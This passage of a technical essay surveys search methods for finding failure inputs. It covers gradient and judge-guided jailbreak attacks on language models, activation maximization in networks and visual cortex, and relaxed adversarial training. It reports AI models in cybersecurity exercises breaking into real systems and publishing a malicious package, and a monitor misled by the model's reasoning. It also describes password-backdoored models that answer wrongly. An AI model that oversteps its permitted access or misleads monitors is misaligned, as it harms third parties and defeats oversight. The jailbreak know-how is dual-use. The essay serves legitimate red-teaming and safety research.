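|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | not given | 4.0% | not given | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the check for standard refusal phrases overstated success by about 30 percentage points for both small models. It was useless for GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and rarely uses those phrases in that reasoning.

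Success fell steeply as the models got larger. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which make good prompts harder to find. But the three models come from three companies, which trained them differently, so size may not be the cause. Each search also tested only 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, about a thirteenth of the candidates in a standard GCG run, so a longer search might have found many more failures in GPT-OSS.

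GPT-4o may not be a strict judge either. In *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models rate GCG's attacks on Llama 3. GPT-4o rated 81 percent as successful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 45 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 30 percent. The judges also disagreed about which search method was better. GPT-4o put COLD-Attack 20 points ahead of AdvPrompter, while Claude put it 16 points behind.

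Zhu and colleagues found similar errors when they compared judges with their own labels. They counted about 10 percent of attacks on Gemma 2 as successful, while the rates from existing judges ran as high as nearly 40 percent. In one case, a model answered a request about planting a bomb with advice on planting seeds, and all three published judges they tested rated the answer unsafe.

### Searching with a judge's score

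Even an imperfect judge can detect failures that the tester did not think of, which checking for a fixed opening cannot do. But it is hard to get a gradient from a judge, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A tiny change to the prompt shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the chosen token either stays the same or jumps to another, so the judge's score has no useful gradient with respect to the prompt.

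Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, solved this with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that researchers often use to train systems by reward. If R(y) is the judge's score for an answer y, from 0 to 1, and x is the prompt, then

gradient of the average score = average over sampled answers of R(y) × ∇ₓ log p(y | x).

The search samples some answers, has the judge score them, and computes how the prompt affects the probability of each. It then uses the scores to decide which answers to make more likely. The gradient passes through the model under test but not the judge, so the scores could also come from a person or a program.

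With only a few samples, this estimate is noisy. Geisler and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average score of the other samples from each sample's score. Suppose a tester is looking for wrong answers about the color of the sky, and samples one wrong answer, which scores 1, and three correct answers, which score 0. The wrong answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each correct answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The search therefore changes the prompt to make the wrong answer more likely and the correct ones less likely.

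If all four answers are correct, all the weights are zero and the search has no direction. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant so that the search at least moves away from the answers it has. They also add the fixed opening to the samples as a starting point, along with any unacceptable answer the search has already found. The method still needs a hint about what failure looks like, but the hint can be replaced once the search finds something better.

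Geisler and colleagues tested the new score on 200 requests with two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). The table gives success rates.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
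| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

For GCG, the same judge guided the search and measured the results, so some of the gain could come from answers that only this judge labeled harmful. PGD is a better check because a different judge guided its search. Success still rose on every model. Each round with REINFORCE takes more computation, but on Llama 3 it still outperformed ordinary GCG at most running times. On a version of Llama 3 with extra training against harmful output, GCG succeeded 2 percent of the time with the fixed opening and 23 percent with REINFORCE.

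A smaller experiment on Llama 3 tested the effects of the gradient and the score separately. The search did worse when it chose candidate swaps at random than when it used a gradient. But random swaps with the REINFORCE score for picking the best candidate did much better than ordinary GCG, which uses gradients and a fixed opening. As with Thompson's circuit, a more informative score helped more than a better way of proposing changes.

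Another option is to send gradients through the judge as well. Geisler and colleagues describe an earlier method that replaces each generated token with a blend of tokens, so that the judge's score changes smoothly with the prompt. Huang and colleagues work in two steps. They first use the judge's gradient to alter the model's actual answer, usually a refusal, until the judge rates it unsafe. A penalty keeps the altered answer close in meaning to the original, so that the model might still plausibly write it. They then adjust the prompt to bring the model's output closer to the altered answer.

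The judge and the tested model may divide text into tokens differently. For example, the judge that Huang and colleagues used treats "crazy" as one token, while Llama 3 splits it into "c" and "razy". The method therefore has to translate the judge's changes into the tested model's vocabulary before it can adjust the prompt.

On 100 AdvBench requests, this method succeeded against Llama 3 85 or 86 percent of the time, depending on which of two judges scored the results. GCG reached 51 and 41 percent, but Huang and colleagues stopped every method after 100 rounds, a fifth of GCG's usual number. Those 100 rounds took about six times as long with GCG. PAIR uses another language model, rather than gradients, to rewrite the prompt. On a second set of requests, the new method scored higher than PAIR on Llama 3 under one judge, 61 percent to 38, but lower under the other, 72 percent to 75.

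Huang and colleagues call their objective "untargeted" because nobody chooses the answer in advance, though each round of the search sets a target answer and works toward it. The altered answer may also fool the judge, as altered images fool classifiers. To check for this, Huang and colleagues had other models rate Llama 3's final answers. GPT-4o rated 92 percent as unsafe, Claude 78 percent and Gemini 61 percent. Most of the failures were therefore not errors specific to the first judge, but it remains uncertain how many were.

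A judge's errors matter more in a search. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a tester who reads 100 random answers will probably never notice. A search in which the judge rates 10,000 answers will turn up about ten false alarms, even if the model has no failures, and will return them as its best results. Somebody therefore needs to read the failures that a search returns.

A judge's score can also guide a search without gradients. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three programs designed to improve ordinary prompts to maximize a danger score from GPT-5.1 instead. The programs raised the average score of Qwen 3 8B's answers from 0.09 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, without access to the model's internals.

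### Prompts that nobody would type

Gradient searches over tokens often produce gibberish, and a developer might reasonably ask why it matters that a model fails on a string no user would type. Rando and colleagues point out that the strongest attacks now come from people, who use methods such as role-play, persuasion and long conversations that are hard to express as a loss function.

One answer is that the failure is in the model rather than the string. Twenty tokens are too few to dictate an answer of 500 tokens, so most of the content must come from the model. If the model gives detailed instructions that it would normally withhold, the information was already in the model, and training only made it refuse in more familiar situations. A more ordinary prompt might then get past the refusal too. The REINFORCE searches support this view, because they often ended with answers quite unlike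 the fixed opening they started from.

The opposing view is that a flexible enough input can make a network produce almost any output, so a successful search shows only that its string can steer the network. Nobody would conclude from the searches in *Claudini*, for example, that a model was inclined to produce ten random tokens.

A failure reveals more about the model when the search specified less of the output. If the search forced a short target word for word, the result is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. A long, coherent answer that the search did not specify is stronger evidence, although it still doesn't show how often users would see such an answer.

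The objection is much weaker if fluent prompts cause the same failures. COLD-Attack, one of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested, uses gradients but can also reward fluency. With 100 rounds on AdvBench, it succeeded on Llama 3 about as often as GCG (44 percent compared with 41 percent) and took 2.7 hours, while GCG took 42.8.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods against two simple defenses separately. One filtered out prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other used GPT-4 to paraphrase every prompt. These tests also give some idea of how much each method depends on strange text.

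| Method | Success on Llama 3 | After removing improbable prompts | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 41% | 8% | 50% |
| COLD-Attack | 44% | 44% | 53% |
| PAIR | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 86% | 81% | 63% |

The filter removed most of GCG's successes and none of COLD-Attack's, so a gradient search doesn't have to produce gibberish to succeed. But the filter's limit of 1,000 was lenient. It admits text in which the language model gives each token an average probability of only 0.1 percent, and ordinary English is much more predictable than that. A prompt could therefore pass even if no user would write it.

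The paraphrasing results are more surprising. A paraphrase should destroy a string that works only because of its exact tokens, yet GCG's success rate rose from 41 to 50 percent. In many of these cases, a plain rewording of the request might have worked without the optimized string. Paraphrasing the requests without any optimized strings would test this, but the comparison has no such baseline. By contrast, paraphrasing cut the success rate of Huang and colleagues' own method by 23 points, so that method seems to depend more on exact wording.

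A tester can apply the same test to a single failure by rewriting the strange string as a normal sentence. If the model still misbehaves, the failure could affect ordinary users. Otherwise, it may matter only when someone deliberately attacks the model.

### Failures that take hours

All of these searches look for one prompt and one answer. Language models now also work as agents, taking hundreds of actions in a row and reading each result before choosing the next action. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) studies failures in such runs in detail. It covers four incidents, three of which Anthropic had already described in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

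In each incident, a Claude model was attempting an exercise that required it to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models ended up entering real organizations' systems. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work and up to 2,000 actions.

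Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. To find it, a search would have needed the right kind of input, a way to recognize the failure, and enough time.

The input was mostly not the prompt. Anthropic reran parts of three incidents with small changes to see what affected the models' behavior.

| Model | What happened in the run | What stopped the behavior in reruns |
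|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that led to the real internet | A plain statement that the system it had reached was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | The practice computer shut down after 24 hours | Permission to abandon the task, or a statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | A note from the operator that access was prohibited |

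A tester would therefore have had to vary the network, the task and the rules, and different models responded to different changes. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already recognized that it was. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. Adding a 20-token string to the end of the instructions would not have created such an exercise.

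Gradients can't easily be used to search over such situations. The tester has no formula for an outside web server's replies and so can't compute a gradient through them, much as with Thompson's chip. REINFORCE could avoid this problem, because it needs only the probabilities of the model's own words and a score for the run. But with a single score at the end, it would be hard to tell which of 2,000 actions mattered.

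The failure would also have been hard to describe beforehand. Publishing a package is normal for a programmer, and publishing a malicious one may be acceptable inside a sealed exercise. Doing so was unacceptable here because the library was real. A fixed target string can't capture this difference, and a judge would need to know the true state of the network to recognize it.

The model's reasoning could mislead the judge. A monitoring system that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 run flagged about 50 percent of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could. The reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

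A score based on what the model wrote about its situation would have failed too. Anthropic reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of reruns. A search for statements that the target was not real would have optimized for something that had little effect on what the model did.

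The search would also be slow, because GCG's usual 500 rounds have to run one after another. If each round needed a new 10-hour run, the search would take 5,000 hours, or about 208 days. Restarting from a saved point just before the crucial decision would be much faster, as Anthropic's reruns were, but a tester would first need a run that had reached that point.

However, the failure wasn't rare once a model was in the right situation. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and an AI auditor simulated the model's surroundings. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. At that rate, three ordinary runs would miss the problem less than 1 percent of the time, so testers wouldn't need gradients to find it. The hard part was thinking of the situation, which Anthropic could copy from the incidents.

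The 82 percent figure is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor tried to provoke harmful actions. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true of the re-creation, so Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict what the models would do on the real internet.

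## Maximally activating inputs, in networks and in evolved brains

A tester with white-box access can score inputs by how strongly they activate a single unit inside the network, instead of by the model's output. The search then looks for a maximally activating input, the one that activates that unit most. The tester doesn't need to define failure in advance, but the search may return an input that isn't a failure. Neuroscientists have run much the same search on the brains of mice and monkeys, which complicates the claim that gradients are available only for trained networks.

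### Climbing to a unit's maximum

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described the basic method, activation maximization, in 2009. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x, the search starts from random noise and repeats the step

x′ = x + η · ∇ₓa(x),

where η is the step size. This is the same procedure as an attack on an image classifier, except that the score comes from the middle of the network and the image doesn't have to stay close to a photograph.

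Left alone, the search tends to produce a mess. If a unit simply adds up weighted pixels, doubling the contrast doubles the activation, so testers have to cap the brightness or the overall contrast. A unit may also ignore much of the image. Take one that averages four neighboring pixels. A flat gray strip with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 gives an activation of 0.5, and so does a speckled strip with values 1, 0, 1 and 0. Testers therefore maximize

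a(x) − λR(x)

where R measures how unnatural the image looks and λ sets how much that matters. If R is the sum of squared differences between neighboring pixels, it is 0 for the gray strip and 3 for the speckled one, so the search now favors the gray strip. Other testers shift the image slightly between steps, so that only sturdy patterns survive, or search over the inputs of a second network that generates realistic pictures.

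Work by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017 made such pictures, known as feature visualizations, a standard tool for studying image networks. But part of their legibility comes from R, which the tester chose, rather than from the unit.

### What people learn from the pictures

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw images that strongly activate one part of the network, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50 percent. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one reference image, they were right 73 percent of the time with a photograph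 and 65 percent with a synthetic image. The advantage of photographs held for experts and lay people and across most layers.

That result counts against gradient-based search, since finding strongly activating photographs only requires running the network on a large collection. But the test favors photographs, because people had to predict the response to other photographs. A tester who is worried about unusual inputs may not find the relevant ones in a collection of ordinary pictures.

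The pictures can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to build a network whose visualizations show whatever its builder likes, while its behavior on natural images stays the same. A simple version of the trick gives a unit the response

u(x) = c(x) · a(x) + (1 − c(x)) · b(x).

Here c(x) is 1 if the input looks like a natural photograph and 0 otherwise, a(x) is the unit's real job, and b(x) is a decoy. A search that starts from noise begins where c is 0, so it increases b and produces a picture of the decoy.

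This trick requires tampering with the network, but *Don't trust your eyes* also finds that ordinary networks process visualizations very differently from natural images. It also proves that the method is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. A one-dimensional example gives the intuition. Suppose a unit's response to inputs between 0 and 10 peaks at 7. The response might fall smoothly on both sides, or it might have a second peak at 2 that is almost as high. The maximum is the same in both cases, so a tester who knows only the maximum can't tell them apart.

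Planted triggers offer a more practical test because the right answer is known. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) plants 12 triggers of three kinds and tests whether various tools help people identify them. Sixteen of the tools highlight the parts of a given image that most affected the network's answer, so they only have to locate a trigger that is already in the image. Seven others synthesize images and have to produce the trigger themselves. The synthesis tools did better despite the harder task. The paper still reports much room for improvement, and it introduces two new methods.

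So the pictures are worse than photographs for predicting ordinary behavior, and a malicious developer could fake them. They still have some value for finding a pattern that the tester has no example of.

### From pixels to prompts

Text makes activation maximization harder for the same reason as before: a tester has to replace whole tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to the job. (This Thompson is T. Ben Thompson, no relation to the circuit experiments.) Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

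f(x) − λ · H(x),

where f is the activation of the chosen unit and H is the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to the prompt. A low H means predictable text. Twelve-token snippets from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have an average H of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so anything under about 6 still counts as plausible text by this measure.

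No single λ suits every unit, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, tests 32 altered copies of each prompt, and for each λ keeps the best prompt in the whole pool. The final prompts range from readable ones with a weak effect to strange ones with a strong effect. In a search for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B output "dog" next without containing that word, one of the more readable results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". A stronger but much less readable one began with "canine" and ended in code symbols.

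Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar studied one neuron in the tenth layer that responds to phrases introducing an example, including "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds especially strongly to several such phrases together, as in "ie example, if", which hardly anyone would write. A tester would have to scan an enormous amount of text to find these cases. EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, at a similar level of fluency.

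Looking only at the inputs that maximize the same neuron can be misleading. Its activations above 5 come almost only from example phrases, but many other kinds of input produce activations below 5. The search results also vary widely. Sixty runs from different random starts ended with top activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a tester who ran the search only once might have missed the pattern. For a neuron in the third layer, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example, but the researchers could see no theme in them.

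A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is a bad target for the search, so researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is called a feature, and features have a single recognizable meaning more often than neurons do. Researchers can run the same search on a feature because it is a differentiable function of the prompt.

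*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) ran this search on 205 features from the Gemma and Llama model families. It counted only prompts with an H between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing, and compared each method with the strongest example from a training corpus.

| Method | Share of features on which it beat the best corpus example |
|---|---|
| EPO, with a second model rewriting the weak parts | 96.9% |
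| EPO | 95.1% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the corpus examples and a description of the feature | 17.3% |

GPT-4o failed partly because of its instructions. One feature was described misleadingly. It mostly responds to the number "1", which EPO found, while GPT-4o wrote prompts to fit the description. In another case, the corpus examples suggested that a feature responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger responses with famous people from the past. Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because EPO scored a great many candidates during its search, whereas GPT-4o apparently wrote its prompts without seeing how well they did.

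Gradient-free search is much more competitive when it uses the activation scores. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One method, BEAST, builds prompts one token at a time. The language model proposes likely next tokens, and the search keeps the 128 prompts that activate the feature most. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4 percent of the features and lost on the rest. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST in the late ones, and each succeeded on many features where the other failed.

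ADAPT, the paper's own method, combines the two. It starts with prompts from a search like BEAST's, then chooses half its changes using the gradient and half by sampling from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4 percent of the features and BEAST on 84 percent. A tester who wants high activations should evidently use both kinds of search, and the gradient alone helps only a little.

Cardoso and colleagues also checked the gradient's estimates directly by making new token swaps in prompts from earlier GCG runs and recording which ones raised the activation. Among the 1,024 swaps per position with the highest gradient ratings, those near the top of the ranking were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest gains clustered near the top. Many of the helpful swaps drawn from the model's own predictions had poor gradient ratings, and the worst-rated tokens among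 these were mostly punctuation and formatting. This fits the earlier results on target strings, where a shortlist only had to contain a few good swaps.

Chance also affects the results, since repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20 percent of the highest activation in the dataset. Starting from model-written text worked better than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons.

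The study also casts doubt on the premise behind EPO, that fluent prompts are easier to learn from. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the known examples). GCG's prompts are usually gibberish, but raters found clearer patterns in those with higher activations (correlation 0.645). The pattern was nearly always clear in prompts that activated the feature more than the best dataset example did. Penalizing strange text lowered the activations and left the ratings about the same. One rater was an author, and the authors wrote the explanations the raters used, so the ratings may be somewhat generous to all the methods.

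### When a maximum is a failure

"Exmaple" activates a neuron unusually strongly, but it is not a failure input, because the model may still write a sensible sentence after it. Most maximally activating inputs likewise show the extreme end of something ordinary, and every unit must have such an extreme, even in a network with nothing wrong with it.

An input that maximally activates a unit is evidence of a failure only if the activation leads to behavior the developer would object to. To check, the tester can run the model on the input and read the answer. The tester can also hold the unit at a normal value and see whether the misbehavior stops, much as cells were clamped one at a time in the earlier analysis of Thompson's circuit.

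A search can score well by taking a shortcut. In one of ContextBench's tasks, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the model predict "rash" in the sense of a skin condition. Graham and colleagues point out that a shortcut can be informative because it shows what the model responds to.

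ContextBench also includes tasks with a known failure. The researchers trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". EPO searched for prompts that made the wrong answers more likely. It recovered the one-word password in 5.1 percent of cases, and GCG did so in 2.5 percent. Neither recovered the longer ones. If a model reacts only to the complete phrase, "blooming" alone doesn't make the wrong answers more likely, so the search has no signal for keeping that word and looking for "flower".

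Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Optimizing prompts against the model's output again failed to find the trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that detects the trigger from the model's hidden activations, and used EPO to maximize the probe's score instead. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time.

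This is the best evidence that searching on an internal score can find failures, but the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and a tester looking for an unknown failure has none. A sparse autoencoder gets its features without such examples, but the tester then doesn't know which of its thousands of features matter. Cardoso and colleagues report roughly 80 seconds for a single run. At that rate, searching all 16,000 or so features in one layer of a small model would take about 15 days on one graphics processor, whereas a dataset scan covers every feature at once.

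### The same search in visual cortex

Experimenters can't run a backward pass through a living neuron, so for most of the history of neuroscience they looked for a neuron's strongest stimulus by showing the animal pictures they thought might work. Textbooks describe neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, as detectors of edges at particular angles. The standard stimulus for them is a Gabor patch, a small blurred set of stripes.

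Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, found a way to use gradients anyway. On the first day, they showed mice 5,000 photographs for half a second each, plus another 100 photographs ten times each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. Overnight, they trained a neural network as a surrogate model to predict every neuron's response from the image, correcting for where the mouse was looking and whether it was running. It reached about 78 percent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.

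The researchers then picked neurons and ran regularized gradient ascent on the surrogate's prediction for each one. Over the following days, they showed the optimized images to the same neurons in the same mice. The images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and few looked like Gabor patches. The researchers compared the optimized images with the strongest alternatives they could find. The first row below covers five mice, and the other rows cover one mouse.

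| Alternative image | Neurons that responded more to the optimized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The gradient search clearly beat the stimulus that decades of theory had suggested. It beat photographs by a smaller margin, even though the researchers had screened only 5,000 of them. They had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, so the success rate for a random neuron would probably be lower.

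Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did something similar with monkeys, in a later visual area called V4 (*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, 2019). Their images pushed neural activity above the levels that natural images produce. They also aimed for specific patterns across many recording sites, such as raising activity at one site while keeping the others quiet. They call this control unprecedented but not yet perfect.

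When Pope and Belrose compare training a network with raising a child, they assume that nobody can use gradients on a brain. That needs a small correction, because experimenters can choose inputs for a brain using gradients from a network that imitates it. They still can't use those gradients to adjust the brain's synapses, which was the main part of Pope and Belrose's argument.

### Evolving images without a gradient

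Other experimenters score images by the neuron's actual response instead of using a surrogate. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in alert monkeys while a genetic algorithm evolved pictures. The algorithm varies the input codes of an image generator rather than individual pixels. It keeps the codes whose pictures make the neuron fire most and recombines them, much like Thompson's program for the chip. The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did.

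The method needs many pictures, but neurons are quick to test. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a more recent study with monkeys, each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. At that rate, 10,000 pictures take about 42 minutes, not counting breaks, whereas 10,000 five-second tests of Thompson's circuit would take almost 14 hours. The study ran two evolutions side by side on each neuron, each with a different image generator, which is a sensible precaution because a search can only find pictures that its generator can make.

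Experiments on brains can't show how close evolutionary search comes to a neuron's true maximum activation, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on artificial networks without using their gradients. For a unit that had learned to recognize goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of 1.4 million gave 40.55. Evolutionary search reached 72.42 after 10,000 pictures. It beat the best of the 1.4 million photographs in nearly every layer and network they tried.

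Noise is a larger obstacle. Xiao and Kreiman added random variation like that of real neurons, whose spike count for a good picture averages about 20 but varies from one showing to the next. In most layers, the genetic algorithm still found better pictures than random sampling did. A second method, which estimates the gradient by making small changes and measuring their effects, had beaten the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers without noise, but with noise it did worse in every layer and often failed completely.

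If a picture evokes 20 spikes on average, the count typically varies by about 4.5 from one showing to the next, and the difference between two single showings varies by about 6.3. If a small change to the picture raises the average by half a spike, the experimenter would need roughly 640 pairs of showings to measure that increase with a standard error of a quarter of a spike. This would take over five minutes and give the slope for only one of the many possible small changes. A genetic algorithm makes bigger changes, whose effects are easier to tell apart.

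A surrogate gets around the noise in another way, by pooling thousands of recordings before anyone computes a slope. A tester can then query the model as often as needed without recording from the animal again. Xiao and Kreiman note a weakness: the search may reach images for which the model's predictions are wrong. They suggest combining the two approaches, which would mean generating images with the surrogate and testing them on the neuron.

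### How far to trust a surrogate

An optimizer tends to find images whose neural responses a surrogate badly overestimates, just as it tends to find inputs that a judge wrongly flags as failures. The optimized images also usually look unlike anything in the data used to fit the surrogate. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) therefore uses synthetic images, optimized through a model of V4, as a separate and harder test for models of the visual cortex. A model that scores well on naturalistic images may still score poorly on these.

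Researchers can check the surrogate's predictions by showing the optimized images to the animal and recording from its neurons. For the mouse neurons that Walker and colleagues selected, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the measured responses, which is good for single noisy trials.

A more demanding test is whether the surrogate is right about the region around the maximum as well as the maximum itself. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes such a test. For each neuron, the researchers created pictures that differed from the best image in ways that should keep the response high. They also made control pictures by changing the best image in random directions, keeping every control closer to it in pixel terms than any of the other pictures. In live mice, the controls drove the neurons only 55 percent as strongly.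 Closeness to the best image wouldn't explain this result, so the researchers had found directions in which the neurons tolerate change. The evidence for individual neurons is weaker, since the difference was statistically significant for only about 37 percent of them, or 21 percent after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some neurons respond to almost every picture to some degree, so the images that suppress them may be as informative as the ones that excite them. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses gradient ascent and descent on surrogates of neurons from two visual areas of the monkey brain to find each neuron's most and least exciting images. The published version covers 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex and 394 in V4. As a check that doesn't depend on the gradient, the researchers also ranked more than a million naturalistic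 images by the surrogate's predictions. Both methods rely on the same surrogate, so they can share its mistakes. A tester could use the same approach on a language model, for example to find what suppresses a feature linked to refusals.

### Images that fool networks and people

An ordinary image classifier can also serve as a crude surrogate for a person's whole visual system, even though nobody fitted it to brain recordings. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google altered photographs to fool several networks at once, then flashed them at people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations shifted the labels people chose. In a study published in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though neither did. People picked the copy altered to push the networks toward the label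 "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels.

These effects are much weaker than the effects on networks. People in the second study were only slightly more likely to choose one picture over the other. One reason may be that the gradients were computed on networks, and the worst change for a network overlaps only partly with the worst change for a person. A surrogate that better matches people might produce stronger effects, so these experiments don't establish an upper limit on how much images could sway people.

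### Evolved antennas

Some physical designs evolved in a simulator, so a formula for their behavior exists from the start. In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites carrying antennas designed by an evolutionary program, each made of a few pieces of wire bent into an unusual shape. The program scored candidates with software that simulates radio waves, and engineers then built and measured the best designs.

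Simulators of this kind divide the wires into short segments and solve a system of linear equations,

Z(p) · I = V,

where V is the voltage that drives the antenna, I is the list of currents in the segments, and Z depends on the design p, meaning the positions of the bends. The antenna's score S depends on the currents. With the real and imaginary parts of the currents written out as separate numbers, the slope of the score with respect to any one design number is

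dS/dp = −wᵀ · (dZ/dp) · I, where w solves Zᵀ · w = dS/dI.

One extra solve, for w, is enough to give the score's slope with respect to every design number, just as one backward pass is enough for every pixel. In the simplest case, with one segment, Z = p = 2 and V = 6, so the current is 3. If the score is the square of the current, its slope with respect to the current is 6, so w is 3 and the slope with respect to p is −3 × 1 × 3 = −9. Raising p from 2 to 2.01 lowers the score from 9 by about 0.09, as this slope predicts.

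An antenna in use faces only a few changing conditions, such as frequency and direction, and a tester can sweep those without gradients. Gradients are more useful for manufacturing errors. If 20 measurements of the wire can each be off by a tenth of a millimeter, and all of them matter equally, then errors that all worsen performance have 20 times the effect of one error, while random errors typically have about 4.5 times the effect. The same kind of accumulation happens with pixels in a one-step attack. A few random prototypes would probably miss the worst combination of errors, but a tester can find it immediately from the sign of the gradient for each measurement.

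Gradients are available for some evolved designs, through a simulator or a fitted surrogate. Thompson's circuit had neither, and attempts to simulate it never reproduced its behavior. A tester could still fit a surrogate to measurements, as neuroscientists do. Recording 5,000 five-second tests at various frequencies and temperatures would take about seven hours and might map the circuit's thresholds well. But a smooth fit would average away the rare spikes that Thompson had to watch for on his oscilloscope, so following its gradient would never lead to one.

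## Perturbing hidden states instead of words

Some failures depend on situations that nobody can write out as an input. For example, a model might misbehave only when it reads real news from 2040. Paul Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe such a situation instead of producing it. Evan Hubinger develops the idea in the 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and calls such a description, for example "an input that contains news from 2040", a pseudo-input. The adversary looks for pseudo-inputs on which the model would fail, and training penalizes the model for them. The method is "relaxed" because the adversary doesn't have to supply a complete input.

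Christiano required that it still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary be able to easily find any pseudo-input on which the model fails. These conditions conflict because a wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary but requires the model to behave acceptably on more pseudo-inputs. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but "the inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it includes the failure by definition and no model could pass.

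Hubinger preferred to allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come up. For a pseudo-input α, the penalty is

P(an input in use fits α) × P(the model fails, given that the input fits α).

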